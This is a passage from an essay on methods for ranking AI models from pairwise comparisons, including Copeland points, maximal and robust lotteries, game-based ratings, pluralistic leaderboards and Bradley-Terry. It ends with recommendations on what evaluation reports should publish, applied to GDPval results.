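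| Model | Average win rate | Copeland points | Average win rate with copy | Copeland points with copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 3 | 66.25% | 4 |
| B | 63.3% | 1 | 72.5% | 2 |
| Y | 36.7% | 2 | 41.25% | 3 |
| X | 30% | 0 | 35% | 0.5 |

Under Copeland, the order is A, Y, B, X in both pools, and it would stay the same with a hundred copies of X. But Copeland ignores the size of each win. It puts Y second because Y beats both B and X, each by 55% to 45%. Yet Y loses to A on every prompt, and B has a much higher average win rate than Y, so someone choosing a backup for A might reasonably prefer B.

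Copies of a model can still change the Copeland ranking when there is a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each model has one point. Adding a copy of B gives A two points, B and its copy 1.5 each, and C one, so A leads. Ranked pairs and the Schulze method avoid this problem but are more complicated.

Lanctot and colleagues favour maximal lotteries. This method gives each model a probability, chosen so that a model drawn with those probabilities would win, on average, at least half of its comparisons against any opponent. A Condorcet winner gets 100%, so A gets 100% in the four-model example with or without the copy. In the three-way cycle with equal majorities, each model gets one third. If someone adds a copy of B, the two versions share B's third, and A and C keep theirs.

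The probabilities identify a top group but do not rank the other models. To get a full ranking, Lanctot and colleagues remove the top group and repeat the calculation with the remaining models. On AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for AI agents, the first six rounds each selected one model. The seventh split the probability among several models, mainly ChatGLM (0.56) and text-bison-001 (0.43), because no remaining model beat all the others.

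Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* that a small change in the mix of users can greatly change these probabilities. In their example, English-speaking users prefer model 1 to both model 2 and model 3, and model 2 to model 3, each 80% of the time. Spanish-speaking users have the same preferences, except that 80% of the time they prefer model 3 to model 1, which creates a cycle.

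| Share of English speakers | Model 1 beats model 3 | Probability for model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50.6% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 49% | 49.4% | 49.5% | 1% | 49.5% |

Under maximal lotteries, changing one win rate by 1.2 percentage points raises model 3's probability from zero to the same as model 1's. Average win rates stay at about 65% for model 1 and 35% for model 3. Maximal lotteries are much less sensitive than average win rates to copies of a model, but much more sensitive to small changes in win rates near 50%.

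Khalaf and colleagues propose robust lotteries, which set each model's probability to give the best result for the worst-served group of users. They divided Arena's votes into four groups by the language of the prompt. The ordinary method gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all the probability, while the robust version divided it among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. This is useful for a company that can offer several models, but the result depends on how the evaluator divides the users, so the choice of groups replaces the choice of baseline.

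### Ratings from a game

*Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) treats evaluation as a game with three players. One picks a prompt, and the other two, called the king and the rebel, each pick a model. A judge then compares the two models' answers.

- The king scores between −1 and 1, depending on how strongly the judge prefers its model's answer.
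- The rebel gets the opposite score, but always gets −1 if it picked the same model as the king. This discourages it from relying on the king's favourites.
- The prompt player scores more when the judge's preference is stronger in either direction, which rewards prompts that separate the two models.

Players may choose at random with fixed probabilities. The game is in equilibrium when no player can improve its average score by changing only its own choices.

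A model's rating is how much the king's average score would change if the king switched to that model and the other players kept their choices. If the king averages 0.10 in equilibrium and would average −0.15 with model C, C's rating is −0.25. No switch can improve the king's score in equilibrium, so no rating is above zero, and the best models have ratings closest to zero.

A game like this usually has many equilibria, and duplicates can affect which one a computer finds. A common method starts by giving every option equal probability, so with one copy of A and ten of B, A gets 9% and the Bs get 91% combined. Liu and colleagues use a similarity measure to recognise duplicates, so their method starts with 50% for A and 50% for the Bs combined.

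They tested the method with 17 models and Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, then added duplicates of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. With 250 duplicates, Gemini fell far down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking even with 500 duplicates. The method is also designed to handle duplicate models, but this test duplicated only prompts.

Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge. Liu and colleagues warn that it may have favoured its own answers and that nobody should treat the ranking as an objective assessment. Ignoring duplicates can't correct such a bias, because all the scores in the game come from the judge's verdicts. The test also required a lot of judging, with eight ratings for each of 136 pairs of models on every prompt, or 544,000 in total.

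Lanctot and colleagues object to ratings that ignore repeated tasks, because duplicates should sometimes count. If half of a company's staff ask for help with spreadsheets, a model's skill with spreadsheets should matter more to that company. They also tested Nash averaging, an older method that gives the most weight to the tasks on which the leading models do worst. On AgentBench, it used only two of the eight tasks and ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo level with GPT-4, although GPT-4 came first under all nine voting rules. Liu and colleagues' method rewards prompts for a different reason, but a small share of the prompts still largely determines its ratings.

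### Making room for minority tastes

A single ranking can also fail users who disagree with the majority. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models. Sixty percent of users rank them a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. A Bradley-Terry fit ranks the models in the majority's order, so a user who tries only the top three will see a, b and c, the three that the minority likes least.

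Haghtalab and colleagues adapt a condition called local stability. It requires that, for every k, at most 1/k of users prefer any one model outside the top k to all the models in it. Here, 40% of users prefer f to a, b and c, which is more than the one third allowed for a top three, so the ranking fails. A top three of a, b and f would pass, since it includes everyone's favourite.

An evaluator cannot detect this problem from win rates alone. The paper describes a second population with the same win rate for every pair, but in which every user's favourite is a, b or c. To tell the two populations apart, an evaluator needs several comparisons from each user. The proposed method builds the ranking in stages, adding models that suit users the earlier choices served badly. It needs roughly k comparisons per user and chooses each pair based on that user's earlier votes.

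The researchers tested the method on simulated users based on Arena's data, with 20 models and 20 categories of prompt. The new rankings met the condition in every test. The Bradley-Terry ranking failed it for the top four and top five models when users' preferences stayed close to the typical ranking for their category. It failed only for the top five when preferences varied more, and it never failed when they varied most.

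The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. For a single list of k models, it ensures only that at most about 16/k of users prefer any one model outside the list. For a top five, that limit is more than 300%, so it guarantees nothing. The argument for using the method on short lists therefore depends on the simulations.

A high rank also means something different on a pluralistic leaderboard than on an ordinary one. A pluralistic leaderboard could put f in the top three even though every other model beats f by 60% to 40%. This would help someone choosing a few models to try, but it could mislead someone who took a high rank to mean that most people prefer the model.

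### The case for keeping Bradley-Terry

Bradley-Terry's most obvious advantage is simplicity, because readers can estimate any win rate from two scores.

Bradley-Terry copes well with missing data because it can predict the result between two models that nobody has compared. By contrast, Khalaf and colleagues' formula for maximal lotteries treats a pair with no votes as a tie. Other pairs may have too few votes to show reliably which model is better. If one model would beat another 51% of the time, the weaker model will still win a majority of 100 votes about 38% of the time. Copeland would then give the weaker model the whole point for that pair, while a Bradley-Terry fit also uses both models' results against everyone else.

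Statisticians have standard methods for calculating confidence intervals around Bradley-Terry scores. Uncertainty is harder to show for rules whose results can change abruptly, but Khalaf and colleagues prove error bounds for their robust lotteries.

Replacing Bradley-Terry may also have little practical benefit, since allowing for cycles barely improved predictions of new votes in Bakshi and colleagues' study. Lanctot and colleagues found some evidence to the contrary when they used 28,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, to predict the order in which players would finish in 3,000 others. Copeland was significantly more accurate than Elo, while Borda was less accurate. However, predicting a seven-player game is quite different from predicting a choice between two answers.

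Finally, Arrow's theorem means any other way of ranking the models has faults too. Maximal lotteries satisfy all the consistency conditions that Lanctot and colleagues list, but only by giving probabilities instead of a ranking. These arguments justify keeping Bradley-Terry as a leaderboard's main score, but not publishing it alone. Copeland points can be calculated from the same votes, and any large disagreement between the two would show readers that the order depends on the method.

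### When majority voting can escape Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem covers every possible set of rankings, but Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Arrow* that real rankings may follow a pattern that rules out cycles. One such pattern is single-peaked preferences, where the models can be arranged in a line so that each judge has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it on either side. For example, the line might run from the model with the shortest answers to the one with the longest, with each judge preferring a particular length.

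With single-peaked preferences and an odd number of voters, majority voting always gives a consistent ranking and meets all of Arrow's other conditions.

Gordienko and colleagues looked for single-peaked preferences in the 57 subjects of the knowledge test MMLU. Their voters were measures of performance, such as accuracy and speed, rather than judges. Preferences were single-peaked in every subject for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tried (41%). The share was 99% when all the measures were forms of accuracy, but 33% when they included speed or length of output. Single-peaked preferences were therefore most common where the measures already largely agreed.

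The three conditions that Gordienko and colleagues studied were much rarer on OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets. Only four of the 80 datasets met any of them, though majority voting still gave a consistent ranking on 40. On another 21, one model beat all the others, but some lower-ranked models beat each other in a cycle. For the rest, the researchers suggest reporting the smallest group of models whose members all beat every model outside it.

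Single-peaked preferences avoid the problem for majority voting, but not for comparisons against a baseline or average win rates. The preferences in the four-model example are single-peaked when the models are ordered X, B, A, Y, yet A and B can still swap places under both of those methods.

### What a report should publish

Many of these problems would matter less if evaluators published enough data for readers to try other methods. The most useful data would be the full matrix of win rates, with the number of comparisons behind each one. MPI-SWS, a German research institute for software systems, publishes both for every pair of models on its leaderboard, though it leaves out ties. A report should list ties too, because they can change the win rate. A model with 40 wins, 30 ties and 30 losses has a win rate of 57% if the calculation excludes ties and 55% if it counts each tie as half a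 win.

Adding a second baseline requires far fewer verdicts than running a full matrix. With 22 models and 750 prompts, it adds only 15,000. The second baseline should differ from the first in style or strength. In the four-model example, using both X and Y as baselines would show that the order of A and B depends on the baseline. The evaluation report should also directly compare any two models whose order it emphasises.

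Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the random numbers used in a comparison can affect the ranking. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) compared six versions of Llama, first with separate random numbers for each model and then with the same random numbers for all of them. The 8-billion-parameter model tied for first place with a compressed copy of itself when the numbers were separate, but ranked first alone when they were the same.

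The paper also gives an example with three models in which sharing the random numbers changes the ranking, however many answers the evaluator collects. This happens because similar models tie more often when they share random numbers, and the paper's win rates give no credit for ties. If ties counted as half a win, the ranking in that example would be the same with or without sharing. Evaluators should therefore publish their sampling settings and their rule for ties.

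The table applies these requirements to the GDPval results in OpenAI's 2026 announcement of GPT-5.5, which compare AI models' work with that of paid professionals.

| What to publish | What the GDPval figures provide |
|---|---|
| Full win-rate matrix | Each model's results against professionals, with wins and ties combined and no results between models |
| Why the opponents were chosen | A clear answer, since OpenAI's original study explains how it selected the professionals |
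| Settings | Nothing in the percentages themselves, although prompts can affect the result |
| Results under a second baseline | One opponent, though Artificial Analysis's separate version of the test gives the models Elo scores |
| All tested variants | One score per named model, which cannot show how many versions the developer tried |

On wins and ties combined, GPT-5.5 led its predecessor, GPT-5.4, by 1.9 percentage points. The number of ties is unpublished, and if GPT-5.5's tie rate was more than 3.8 percentage points higher than GPT-5.4's, counting each tie as half a win would put GPT-5.4 ahead. Publishing the ties would settle this without any new grading. Comparing the two models directly on the 220 public tasks would take experts more than 220 hours, and the result would have a margin of error of about 7 points, which could confirm a clear lead but not separate two nearly equal models.
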